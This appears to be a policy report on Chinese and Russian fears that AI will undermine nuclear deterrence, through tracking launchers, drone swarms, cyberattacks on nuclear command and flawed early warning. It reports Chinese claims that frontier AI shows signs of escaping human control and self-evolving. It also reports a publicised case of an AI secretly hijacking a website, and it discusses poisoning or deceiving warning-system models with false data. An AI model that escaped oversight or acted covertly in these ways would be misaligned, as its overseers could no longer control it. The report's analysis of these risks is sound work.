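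China has only six missile submarines in service, compared with 14 in the US Navy, so an opponent would have fewer to follow. An expert at the University of International Relations in Beijing says that China's boats all perform worse than those of other nuclear powers. Zhao Tong and Li Bin, whom Jia and Wang quote, pointed out in 2019 that the same underwater drones threaten both missile submarines and ordinary attack submarines. China might therefore conclude that its nuclear deterrent at sea was in danger even if the United States were hunting only attack submarines. Chinese analysts also see an opportunity, since China could use cheap drones to follow other countries' submarines.

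Drone swarms could threaten the forces on land. The drones in a swarm coordinate with one another, so if defenders shoot some down, others can take over their tasks. Swarms are also cheap enough to send in large numbers and exhaust the defenders' ammunition. Jia and Wang cite Lanchester's square law, a rule of thumb under which a force's strength grows with the square of its size, so twice as many drones would be four times as strong.

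In July 2021 an opinion article in *PLA Daily* warned that swarms could get through several layers of air defence and destroy China's means of retaliation in a pre-emptive strike. This would give the opponent "unilaterally assured destruction", a play on the Cold War phrase "mutual assured destruction". Possible targets include missile launchers, command facilities and early-warning radars. A small conventional warhead can wreck a launcher truck or a radar antenna much more easily than a silo.

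A swarm need not carry nuclear weapons, so a president who would never order a nuclear first strike might consider a conventional attack on the same targets, particularly if a war had already begun. Chen and Zhu expected that stealthy uncrewed weapons would give states a less risky way to attack. Chinese military writers worried about conventional attacks on nuclear forces before they wrote much about AI. In 2018 Zhang Yan of the National Defense University argued that long-range precision weapons could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces without carrying nuclear warheads.

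### Cyberattack on NC3

Chinese experts also fear that AI will make it easier to stop a launch order from reaching the missiles. AI programs could search large amounts of data about a command network for weaknesses, including zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the defenders do not yet know about. AI-enabled malware could also rewrite its own code so that security software fails to recognise it.

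Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology argued in 2021 that the speed of such an attack could create pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. The victim would have little time to detect the intrusion, issue a warning and work out who was responsible. This would be especially dangerous for a country that launches on warning. If its screens went blank, its leaders might have only minutes to decide whether they were seeing a technical fault, espionage or the start of a nuclear attack. Some Chinese analysts also worry that terrorists or a third country could use "smart intrusions" to set nuclear-armed states against each other.

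Chinese writers cite as a precedent the Bush and Obama administrations' efforts to sabotage North Korea's nuclear weapons programme through cyberattacks, and think China could face something similar. But China's command network is probably a much harder target than North Korea's.

They mostly propose conventional remedies, such as adding backup links and making the network's layout harder to predict. AI can also help defenders find flaws before an attacker does. Some Chinese experts expect this to lead to a continuous race in which each side looks for flaws in the other's nuclear systems and repairs its own. In such a race, neither government could be sure on a given day that its orders would get through.

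Much of this writing dates from 2020 and 2021, when the danger was largely hypothetical. By 2026 Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, was saying that AI was already speeding up the discovery of software flaws. Xiao warns that governments that distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. A ban on attacking nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would address this concern directly.

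### How the threats combine with missile defence

Each of these methods would probably leave some missiles intact, which missile defence would then have to stop. Ding and Jiang therefore treat American offensive and defensive AI as a single problem. They note that the US Missile Defense Agency is using machine learning to track targets and tell them apart, and that a system called Pathfinder uses AI to analyse data from North American warning sensors. So far Pathfinder has been shown to track small drones, which is much less demanding than intercepting ballistic missiles. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, also describes both concerns: AI could help the United States find Chinese launch sites on land and at sea, and then help it defend against whatever China fired back.

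A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why the combination matters. Suppose China has 100 launchers with one missile each, and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying any launcher it finds. If the attacker finds 30% of the launchers, it destroys 27 on average and 73 survive. If AI raises the detection rate to 90%, it destroys 81 on average and 19 survive. A missile defence that stops 80% of the surviving missiles would then let about four through.

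| Launchers found | Launchers surviving | Missiles getting past the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73 | about 15 |
| 60% | 46 | about 9 |
| 90% | 19 | about 4 |

China loses another nine launchers for every ten-point rise in the detection rate, but the later losses matter more because they take a larger share of the launchers that remain. A rise from 30% to 40% removes about an eighth of the surviving launchers, while a rise from 80% to 90% removes about a third. A country whose launchers are already fairly easy to find therefore has more to fear from the next improvement in surveillance.

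The calculation assumes that the attacker strikes everything at once and that China doesn't fire before the attack arrives. It leaves out submarines and silos. It also assumes that the defence stops the same share of missiles however many are fired, though a real defence with a fixed stock of interceptors would do better against a few missiles than against many. If each missile carried several warheads, considerably more than four warheads could arrive.

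Decoys could greatly change the result. Suppose China adds 100 dummy launchers that the attacker cannot tell from real ones. At a 90% detection rate, the attacker finds 180 apparent launchers. If it has only 100 weapons to use against them, it will hit about 50 real launchers and destroy 45. Fifty-five survive instead of 19, and 11 missiles get past the defence. But if the attacker has 180 weapons, or its software learns to recognise the dummies, the decoys do not increase the number of surviving launchers.

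The calculation also assumes that finding one launcher doesn't affect the odds of finding another. But one method of detection might work against nearly all the launchers or fail against nearly all of them. Suppose it has a 90% chance of revealing every launcher and a 10% chance of revealing none. The average number of survivors is still 19, but the actual number will be either about 10 or 100. The chance that no missile gets through rises from about 2% to 12%, but there is also a 10% chance that about 20 will. That risk might deter a cautious attacker, but a cautious defender would still worry about the 12% chance that its retaliation fails completely.

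Even four nuclear missiles could kill millions of people, so a sane American president might be as unwilling to attack as before. China worries that the president might decide otherwise in a crisis, or might use the advantage for blackmail. Huang (2020), in *智能武器* ("Intelligent Weapons"), argues that states that lead in AI will be more willing to use strategic nuclear weapons or threaten to use them.

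### Chinese doubts about the threat

Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University disagree with this argument. They think AI will greatly improve conventional forces but have little effect on nuclear deterrence. They complain that many social scientists extrapolate from spectacular successes such as AlphaGo without learning what the technology can do.

Their basic objection is that AI can only process what sensors pick up. If a missile is too small or flies too low for a radar to detect, better software will not help. Deliberate deception and a lack of data also make it hard to track nuclear forces.

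They then argue that finding the weapons would not be enough to destroy them. Drones with conventional warheads cannot break hardened silos, and a drone with a nuclear warhead would be less effective than an ordinary ballistic missile. A large country can hide launchers in mountain tunnels deep inside its territory, where drones would struggle to find and destroy them all. There are too few underwater drones to find and sink every missile submarine.

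Jia and Wang are equally doubtful about missile defence. Drones could in theory shoot down missiles just after launch, but only from close to the launch site. The missiles are much too fast for them later in flight. AI could help existing interceptors identify their targets, but it would not make the interceptors cheap or the system reliable. Jia and Wang conclude that no major power would gain a reason to strike first. They even expect AI to make war between China and the United States less likely, by improving each side's ability to destroy the other's conventional forces.

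They are probably right about silos. A silo's location seldom changes, so an attacker with accurate nuclear missiles doesn't need AI to find it, and a swarm adds little. Their other points are weaker. An attacker with missile defences doesn't have to destroy every launcher, as the calculation shows, and a launcher normally has to leave its tunnel to fire. The ocean's size protects submarines less if they must pass through narrow waters to reach it. Their case also covers only finding, destroying and intercepting missiles, so it doesn't address the fear of a cyberattack on NC3.

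Some Chinese experts who do take the threat seriously think China can manage it. Chen and Zhu wrote that the instability caused by AI was "not completely unsolvable", because a country could harden its silos, attack the enemy's sensors or mislead the enemy's AI with deceptive data. They also warned that these steps could make the other side's assessments less accurate and lead to accidental escalation.

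### Why China wants AI in early warning

Jia and Wang observe that a country with a reliable second-strike capability does not need to be able to launch on warning. China nevertheless seems to want that option. The US Department of Defense believes China is building sensors on the ground and in space for this purpose. According to a report that Saalman cites, these probably include warning satellites and over-the-horizon radars. In a nuclear campaign, orders would most likely go from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the regional commands to save time.

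Launching on warning of an attack fits awkwardly with China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, because China would have started a nuclear war if the warning turned out to be false.

Chinese experts hope AI could reduce this risk. Satellites and radars produce more data than officers can examine in the few minutes available. AI could screen the data, help separate real attacks from false alarms and leave leaders more time to decide. Some scholars also want it to suggest possible responses. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that more reliable early warning would make misjudgement less likely. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) quotes Chinese researchers who list more autonomous launchers, along with better intelligence and command systems, among the basic ways to combine AI with nuclear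 weapons.

The same literature describes several ways in which AI could make a warning system worse:

- **Scarce data.** Countries have fortunately had very little experience of nuclear attack, so developers have few real examples from which to train a model. It may perform well in tests and fail in an unfamiliar crisis.
- **False data.** An enemy could forge radar signals or mislead sensors. Ding and Jiang warn that this might even cause an AI system to start an unnecessary nuclear attack.
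- **Poisoned data.** An enemy that understood how a model weighed information could reveal or hide things to manipulate its conclusions. For example, it might repeat a harmless pattern of bomber flights until the model learned to ignore it.
- **Deepfakes.** Someone could pass fabricated audio or video of a country's leaders to another country's intelligence service. This could deceive human analysts as well as software, so keeping a person in charge would not be a complete remedy.

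Officials could also reject a correct warning. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyberspace governance, points out that people may doubt an opaque system's conclusions in an emergency.

Ding and Jiang discuss most of these faults as weaknesses of American systems. Yet they advise China to use intelligent technology to improve its own early warning and command systems, because they think this would make analysis more accurate and give leaders longer to decide. Chinese systems would face many of the same problems. Faster analysis also might not give leaders more time to think, since they could fire sooner instead of using the time saved to check a warning.

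Most Chinese experts in this debate therefore do not want to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether. Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre wrote in 2026 that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications was unrealistic and that both countries should consider its benefits. Sun would rather break nuclear decisions into steps, identify the risks at each one and look for red lines that both sides could accept.

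### What China has done in response

China has made its forces harder to find and its missiles harder to stop. Ding and Jiang point to the DF-41, a mobile intercontinental missile that can carry several warheads for different targets. They also say the DF-17, a shorter-range hypersonic missile, might carry a nuclear warhead, although the state news report they cite calls it conventional. That ambiguity may help deter an attack, but it could also cause an American commander to mistake one kind of missile for the other. To protect its chain of command, China has placed command posts underground, on road vehicles and in aircraft, according to the report cited by Saalman.

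The PLA is also developing ways to interfere with an opponent's surveillance, command systems and nuclear forces. Ding and Jiang list progress in anti-submarine warfare, drones, electronic warfare and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They present this as a response to American pressure, but an American planner would see some of it as a threat to US submarines and satellites.

China's mobile missiles and protected command posts are good evidence that it fears a first strike, but weaker evidence that AI caused this fear. China was already testing the mobile DF-41 missile by 2017, before most of the Chinese literature on AI and nuclear weapons appeared. AI has more likely intensified an older fear of American satellites, precision weapons and missile defences, so a limit on AI alone would leave much of the fear in place.

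A remedy would also be hard to negotiate. China's launchers are safer if nobody knows where they are, and the information needed to verify an agreement could help an opponent's software find them. Sun accepts that mutual transparency about nuclear weapons is unlikely in the near term. Jiang (2026) argues in *What is nuclear order?* that the nuclear order built by the United States and the Soviet Union has ended for good and that nothing has yet replaced it. Qi suggests a mutual no-first-use promise, which would not require China to reveal anything about its forces. But the promise would be easy to break and would not stop the United States from improving its ability to track Chinese missiles.

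## China's fear of escalation, loss of control and a decisive American lead

Chinese military specialists have reason to worry about AI beyond the risk that an enemy could find their missiles. One danger they describe is that a small clash could escalate faster than leaders in Beijing could manage.

### Crises that nobody can steer

*Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare, most of them by people from the PLA or the defence industry. Almost all the articles that discussed escalation predicted that AI would make it harder to control. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology expected more "uncertainty and uncontrollability" in how crises begin and grow, and authors from the PLA Air Force agreed.

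Chinese authors worried that AI might turn a conventional clash into a nuclear one in several ways. Faster operations leave leaders less time to decide. Commanders may hand decisions to autonomous weapons, which could take steps that nobody ordered and push both sides towards what some authors call "infinite escalation". Complex AI systems are hard to explain and therefore hard to predict, and states in a race may deploy them before testing them properly. Automated attacks and defences in cyberspace could also escalate beyond human control.

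A hypothetical case shows how these problems can combine. An American drone turns sharply near a disputed reef, and software on a Chinese ship classifies the turn as an attack. The ship shoots the drone down. American software classifies the shot as the start of a salvo and recommends hitting the ship within two minutes. No leader has chosen to fight, and neither government knows that the first shot was a mistake. In the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian's warning about misread cyber incidents extends to malfunctions like this.

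Older Chinese doctrine expresses much more confidence about managing escalation. According to Bresnick, Chinese military theorists hold that a crisis creates opportunities that a skilful government can seize, and official PLA guidance from 2013 treats measured escalation as a possible way to reach political goals. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* emphasises controlling escalation. Chinese strategists have become more cautious about what they call "war situation control", but they still seem to think they can steer a local conventional war through planning and technology. They are less confident about controlling nuclear escalation.

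China's behaviour has often fitted this doctrine. It cut off channels to the US military after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, Chinese officials did not answer calls from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Senior American officials think China is trying to change how the United States operates by taking risks near US forces and declining to use crisis channels.

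To gain from a crisis in this way, a government has to raise the tension by a chosen amount, watch the response, and stop once the other side gives ground. Its leaders need time to see the effect of each step, and their forces have to stop when ordered. The AI articles cast doubt on whether any of these conditions would be met.

A small increase in the risk of losing control can make a crisis not worth provoking. Suppose a government gains 1 unit if a crisis ends as it intended and loses 99 if the crisis runs out of control, which happens with probability *p*. The expected gain is (1 − *p*) − 99*p*, or 1 − 100*p*, so provoking the crisis is worthwhile only if *p* is below 1%. At 0.5%, the government gains half a unit on average. If AI raises the probability to 2%, the government loses one unit on average, even if neither side's aims have changed.

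A Chinese leader who believed that AI made crises less predictable might provoke fewer of them, or might instead count on Washington being more frightened. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a state can benefit from a danger that neither side fully controls, as long as the other side backs down first. Bresnick saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its approach or its official guidance. The contrast between the articles and the doctrine is also Bresnick's. The articles were about technology and may not have been meant to criticise how China handles crises.

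The fear of rapid escalation has since appeared in a much more authoritative source, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*. In November 2026 it published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance") under the byline Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan (2026) writes that intelligent command systems shorten the time for decisions and that an algorithm's misjudgement could easily make a conflict escalate quickly.

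Qi Haotian, an international relations scholar at Peking University, doubts that controlling the launch button would be enough. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026), Qi points out that AI is embedded at many points in a long chain of people and machines, and that a battlefield could move too fast for commanders to keep up or "seduce" them into escalating. Qi also thinks the problem is worse than an ordinary security dilemma, in which two states only want to be safe, because China and the United States both want to use the new technology to change the situation in their own favour.

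### From position papers to *Qiushi*

The Chinese government's first detailed statement on military AI was a 2021 position paper on regulating its use. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the position paper's list of dangers, which includes strategic miscalculation, "escalation of conflicts" and damage to the global strategic balance. Chinese diplomats have to stand by the position paper because it is an official document, but it is a weak guide to what China fears most, because the dangers are so general that almost any government could have listed them. Qi summarises the official position as a call for all countries, especially the major powers, to develop military AI prudently, which required no concession from China.

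The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 has higher political standing, since Chinese state media credit it to Xi's leadership, but it contains less about war. A commentary on the website China-US Focus lists principles such as a "people-centered approach" and "AI for good". Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) ("Strengthen Risk Awareness, Ensure Safety and Controllability") quotes the initiative's call to keep making AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. Chinese officials have repeated the word "controllable" ever since, but the initiative does not specify what might go out of control.

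China's November 2025 white paper on arms control is a more authoritative source on military matters. According to Qi, it groups AI with outer space and cyberspace as new areas where all countries, particularly the major powers, should take part in making rules based on broad consensus. This is good evidence that China wants to help write the rules, but it shows little about which capabilities worry China.

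In a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control and that measures against loss of control must improve as the technology advances. According to Xinhua, he also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi is the most senior Chinese source for these concerns, and the Chinese account of his meeting with Trump in September repeated the phrase about human control. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) is sceptical. It treats the speech as part of a competitive strategy in which China wants its new World AI Cooperation Organization to counterbalance American influence over global norms, though Xi may well want both safer AI and more influence.

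The *Qiushi* essay is the most alarming of the official texts. Qing Yuan writes that the most capable AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. In English, an intelligence explosion usually means that AI improves itself at an accelerating rate. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that some Chinese readers take the term, *zhineng baofa*, to mean "intelligence burst", which might mean only rapid progress. Accelerating self-improvement seems the better reading, because Qing Yuan says earlier in the essay that advanced AI agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution.

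It is harder to judge how far the essay reflects the leadership's views. Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view. The byline gives no post or institution for Qing Yuan, who does not call for AI development to slow down. Eleven days later, *Qiushi*'s website published a shortened version of the essay, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?"). It repeated the warning, so the editors evidently still stood by it, but it does not count as a second source.

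The warning also takes up only one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan gives more space to foreign export controls, the gap between rich and poor countries, and the slowness of international rule-making. The essay proposes starting with joint work on climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, because these subjects are not sensitive. These proposals are modest for someone who thinks human survival may be at stake. Qing Yuan argues that they have to be, because geopolitical rivalry has put broad agreement out of reach for now and has stalled cooperation on military AI.

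Other party publications are calmer. In June 2026 the party journal *Hongqi Wengao* published an article by Yang Jianlei as part of *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The Stronger AI Becomes, the More We Need What?"). Yang describes AI as a tool with no will of its own and warns that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement. In January *People's Daily* had published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence"), a dialogue with Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The party press seems to be airing several views without having settled on one.

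China's domestic rules are some evidence that officials take loss of control seriously. In September 2026 the authorities released version 3.0 of an AI Safety Governance Framework. Sun Ruiting (2026), in *筑牢国家网络安全屏障* ("Build a Strong National Cybersecurity Barrier"), a *Guangming Daily* commentary, says that it sets minimum safety requirements for autonomous agents. The framework covers checks on training data, tests of whether a model's values match human ones, and monitoring after release. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that American researchers describe. Such requirements take developers time and money, so they are better evidence of official concern than a speech. They are not conclusive, because a regulator who did not fear catastrophe would still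 want agents to follow instructions.

### Party rule, hackers and terrorists

China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, has a different set of priorities. On 13 September 2026 Chen published an essay on AI in a magazine on cyberspace affairs. The financial news site JRJ (2026), in *人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* ("AI Development Brings Six Major Risks and Challenges"), gives Chen's six risks in this order:

1. Hostile forces could use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict.
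2. AI is making it faster and cheaper to find software flaws and write malware.
3. Foreign intelligence agencies can collect more secrets, and Chinese users leak data by using foreign AI products.
4. Countries that lead in AI use technology controls and monopolies to hold others back.
5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and outdated laws make society harder to govern.
6. AI is changing the nature of warfare.

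AI escaping human control is not among the six. Thorbecke (2026) observes in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that Chen does not mention human extinction either, although executives and researchers in Silicon Valley had spent the previous week warning about it.

Chen's ministry exists to protect the party's hold on power, so Chen naturally puts political security first, and a larger threat would justify a larger ministry. But the fear extends beyond the ministry. Lonergan finds that China views the risks of AI in terms of regime and party security as well as international security. The translator David Cowhig explains in an introduction to Chen's essay that if anyone can mass-produce persuasive and apparently human writing, an opponent could undermine the party's ideology and leadership at little cost (Cowhig, 2026).

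Such a campaign could be destabilising in the strict sense, because a government that believes a rival is using AI to provoke an uprising may treat fake videos as the start of an attack. Qi fears that large amounts of false audio, video and news could disrupt a rival's decision-making as well as its public opinion, at a time when China and the United States already suspect each other's intentions.

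China spends heavily on controlling this sort of material. According to Sun Ruiting, a campaign by the internet regulator against fake news, impersonation and other abuses of AI had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts by September 2026. The campaign shows that China can act without an agreement, but it is weak evidence of how much the party fears AI in particular, since China censored the internet long before AI could write convincingly. An agreement would also be hard to reach, because Washington would probably see a ban on foreign AI-generated political content as censorship.

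Cyberattack is a more promising subject, since both governments have networks to protect. Chen names two American systems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which machines attack machines. Chen writes that some states and organisations can now find flaws in bulk and automatically link them into a complete attack. Thorbecke reports that in September 2026 Calif, a small Californian company, simulated a major breach of WeChat, the app on which much of daily life in China depends. This must have worried Beijing, though WeChat's owner, Tencent, has since reduced the risk.

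Attackers could be criminals as well as governments. Qing Yuan writes that criminals used AI in 2026 to automate attacks on water and electricity systems in several cities around the world, and that investigators traced the attacks to several countries. China's State Security Ministry has also publicised a case of AI misbehaving, which China News Service reported in *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛”* (2026) ("AI 'Hijacks' Website and Secretly Builds 'Underground Forum'"). This suggests that the ministry wants the public to take misbehaving AI seriously, even though Chen left it off the list that same month.

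Biological weapons receive less official attention. Xiao Qian worries that AI could give small groups or individuals abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. In the same collection, Sun Chenghao lists biosecurity and help for terrorists among the risks that no country can handle alone. Both work at a Tsinghua centre that talks regularly with Americans, and both were arguing for cooperation, so they had reason to choose dangers that the two countries share. Neither Chen's list of six risks nor Qing Yuan's essay includes biological attack. Xiao and Sun are probably sincere, but there is little evidence that China's leaders consider the risk a high priority.

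### An American lead, or exclusion by America

China might fear that the United States will gain a decisive lead in general-purpose AI, one so large that China could neither catch up nor defend itself. Or it might mainly fear being shut out by controls on advanced chips and by rules that others have written. The difference matters for negotiation because a limit on the most capable AI might relieve the first fear but would not relieve the second, and could make it worse.

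The Tsinghua collection also contains the fullest comparison of the American and Chinese approaches, by Lu Chuanying, now at Tongji University. Lu expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to affect the distribution of international power. Lu thinks the United States is pursuing it by relying on a few large companies to build ever more capable models, while China concentrates on computing networks, data and practical uses, and hopes that general abilities will build up as AI spreads through the economy. According to Lu, China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI.

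Lu expects the American path to bring quicker breakthroughs and a short-run advantage, but to leave the United States little room to change course if the one technique it has committed to stops working. In Lu's view, China's path is steadier but harder to coordinate, and nobody can say when it will produce a breakthrough. Lu does not rank one path above the other, which suggests that Lu does not expect the first country to reach AGI to dominate the rest. However, Lu was writing in English for a collection about cooperation and had reason to sound calm.

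China's public plans fit Lu's description. Cowhig lists six areas in the government's "AI Plus" programme: science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation. If China's leaders thought that one breakthrough would decide everything, they would more likely concentrate their scarce chips on a few frontier projects, although a secret project would not appear in the plan.

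Some official language suggests a fear of falling behind. Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". The sixth risk Chen lists is that whoever has the algorithms to see, judge and strike most precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield, and Chen cites the American and Israeli conflict with Iran as an example. Lonergan quotes the latest five-year plan's instruction to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Any ambitious government might write this. It describes a race in which the leader has an advantage, but doesn't suggest that the race could end suddenly and permanently.

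Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave the clearest expression of the stronger fear in a blog post that spread widely after it was published in September 2026. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu imagines a future in which a few companies control the best AI and everyone else has to make do with weak versions, and especially does not want the American company Anthropic to be in control. Liu fears private monopoly at least as much as American power, and has no authority to speak for the government.

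Chinese companies are also talking openly about AI that improves itself. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist treats the idea as ordinary. The blogger has the impression that these companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). If Chinese officials think the same, that would help explain why so few of them write about a decisive lead, since most arguments that such a lead is possible depend on superintelligence.

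Complaints about exclusion are much easier to find, including from Xi, who in the July speech urged countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI and placing one country's security above another's. Chen's fourth risk covers blacklists of companies, technology controls, monopolies over standards and closed systems. Qing Yuan accuses "individual countries" of repeatedly imposing unilateral export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Yang lists dependence on foreign suppliers for high-end training chips and a habit of improving on other people's ideas among China's main technical bottlenecks. These complaints are specific and consistent over time. They also help China win support from poorer countries, so judging by how often they appear probably overstates how much exclusion matters compared with other fears.

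Not all Chinese writers think China is losing ground. *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From Technological Change to Global Governance"; Zhou Li, 2026) argues that the gap at the frontier keeps narrowing. Its main example is Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked fourth of 189 models. Zhou also reports a common view in the industry that electricity has replaced chips as the main constraint, which would favour China. Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance acknowledges that Chinese models still trail the most advanced American ones. Its deputy director, Cai Cuihong, thinks more American pressure would backfire by turning a race to catch up with closed American models into a contest between open-source ecosystems, the outcome Washington fears most.

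None of these official texts describes an American lead in AI as a threat to China's survival. This is only weak evidence that officials do not see it that way, since any who did might keep quiet to avoid discouraging Chinese companies. But the theory that rivals will deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage assumes a fear that China's government has so far not expressed in public.

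China's reaction to American calls for restraint does not show whether it fears a decisive American lead. Beijing dismissed some of the warnings of September 2026 as "fearmongering" and, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), sees the calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. A government that feared such a lead ought to welcome a slowdown in the United States, but it would reject one that also bound China and left it permanently in second place, and it would ignore an American promise that it could not check. A better test would be an offer in which American companies paused first, in a way that China could confirm, while Chinese companies were free to catch up, though no American government is likely to make that offer.

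## What Russia and the United States regard as destabilising

Russia's nuclear doctrine focuses on American missile defences, precision weapons and drones. It does not mention AI, though AI could improve all of these. American officials write more about Chinese AI, but they mostly treat it as economic competition or an aid to hackers, and seldom connect it with nuclear war.

### The dangers Russia lists

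The most authoritative Russian source is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). It binds every government body involved in nuclear deterrence and is also meant to influence foreign governments. President Vladimir Putin approved it on 19 November 2024, just after the United States had allowed Ukraine to fire long-range American missiles into Russia. It replaced a version from June 2020, available in English as CNA's *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020).

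The principles list ten military risks that could develop into threats of aggression. One entry covers missile defences, intermediate- and shorter-range missiles, precision non-nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons and "unmanned combat vehicles of various basing modes". The only unmanned vehicles in the 2020 version of this entry were aircraft, so the new wording adds land and sea drones. Another entry covers anti-satellite weapons and weapons in space. Most of the rest are older complaints, such as large military exercises near Russia's borders and the expansion of hostile alliances.

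AI could make many of these weapons more dangerous by improving targeting and missile defence in the ways Chinese specialists fear, and by letting drones continue an attack after the defender jams their radio links. A Russian planner who fears these weapons therefore has reason to fear American AI as well. But this is an inference, because the principles are direct evidence only that Russia fears the weapons.

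American intelligence agencies believe this fear is real. In its annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judges that Moscow sees American long-range precision weapons and future missile defences as threats to its nuclear deterrent. The agencies have secret sources and little reason to make Russian complaints sound better founded than they are, so their judgement is stronger evidence of the fear than another Russian speech would be.

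### When Russia might use nuclear weapons

The principles also give five conditions that would make nuclear use possible. AI could affect at least three of them:

- Russia receives "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking it or an ally.
- An adversary's actions affect critical state or military infrastructure, and its loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response.
- Russia receives reliable data that a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or other aerial weapons has crossed its border.

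People or software interpret sensor data to judge whether the conditions about missile and air attacks have been met. Forged signals or a badly trained model could therefore cause a nuclear war, which Chinese experts also fear.

The condition about infrastructure refers to "actions", a term broad enough to include a cyberattack. An AI system that found flaws in a Russian command network could help an adversary meet this condition without a physical attack. Even spying on the network could be dangerous, because reading its messages requires much the same access as shutting it down.

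The 2024 revision also lowered the threshold for answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, the 2020 version required a threat to "the very existence of the state", while the new one requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus.

These conditions do not automatically trigger nuclear use. The president decides, and one of the listed principles is to keep adversaries uncertain about when, where and on what scale Russia might use nuclear weapons. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia on lorries and damaged long-range bombers at several air bases, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Its missile submarines and land-based missiles were unharmed, so it could still retaliate against a nuclear attack.

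Ukraine said it had used 117 drones, each with its own operator. If software could fly the drones and choose their targets, an attacker could strike far more bases at once without training hundreds of pilots. Such an attack would come much closer to disrupting Russia's nuclear response.

### Why Russia's fear differs from China's

Russia has many more nuclear weapons than China, so better surveillance alone is less of a threat to it. Suppose Russia has 1,550 deployed warheads, the limit set by New START, and an American attack destroys 95% of them. About 78 survive, and if missile defences stop 80% of those, about 16 reach the United States. In the earlier example of a Chinese force with 100 single-warhead missiles, only about four got through, even though the attack destroyed a smaller share. Russia has more reason to worry about an attack on its leaders and communications, because that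 could stop all the surviving missiles at once.

The US Intelligence Community says the Kola Peninsula, in the Arctic, hosts about two-thirds of Russia's second-strike capability, including seven missile submarines. An opponent looking for these submarines could focus its sensors on the surrounding waters instead of searching whole oceans.

Russia has spent a great deal on weapons that could get past missile defences. In 2018 Putin announced several, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead. He presented them as a response to American defences. The US Intelligence Community reports that Russia continues to modernise its arsenal despite several failed tests of new systems. National prestige may explain some of this persistence, but the spending is still much stronger evidence that Russia fears American missile defences than a diplomatic complaint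 would be.

These purchases also show that fear of a first strike can make a state want more automation. Poseidon has to travel for long periods with little or no contact with its operators. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, known in the West as "Dead Hand", to send launch orders to surviving missiles if an attack had killed the leadership or cut its communications. A government that fears for its chain of command might therefore support human control in general but want an exception if its leaders are killed.

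### What Russia and China say together

On 8 May 2025 Russia and China set out their shared fears about strategic stability in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025). Their main concern is an attack in which the United States or its allies use precision conventional weapons, perhaps together with nuclear ones, to destroy most of a country's nuclear forces, and then use missile defences to intercept a "radically weakened retaliatory strike". According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*, the statement is more specific and much longer than what the two governments had said before.

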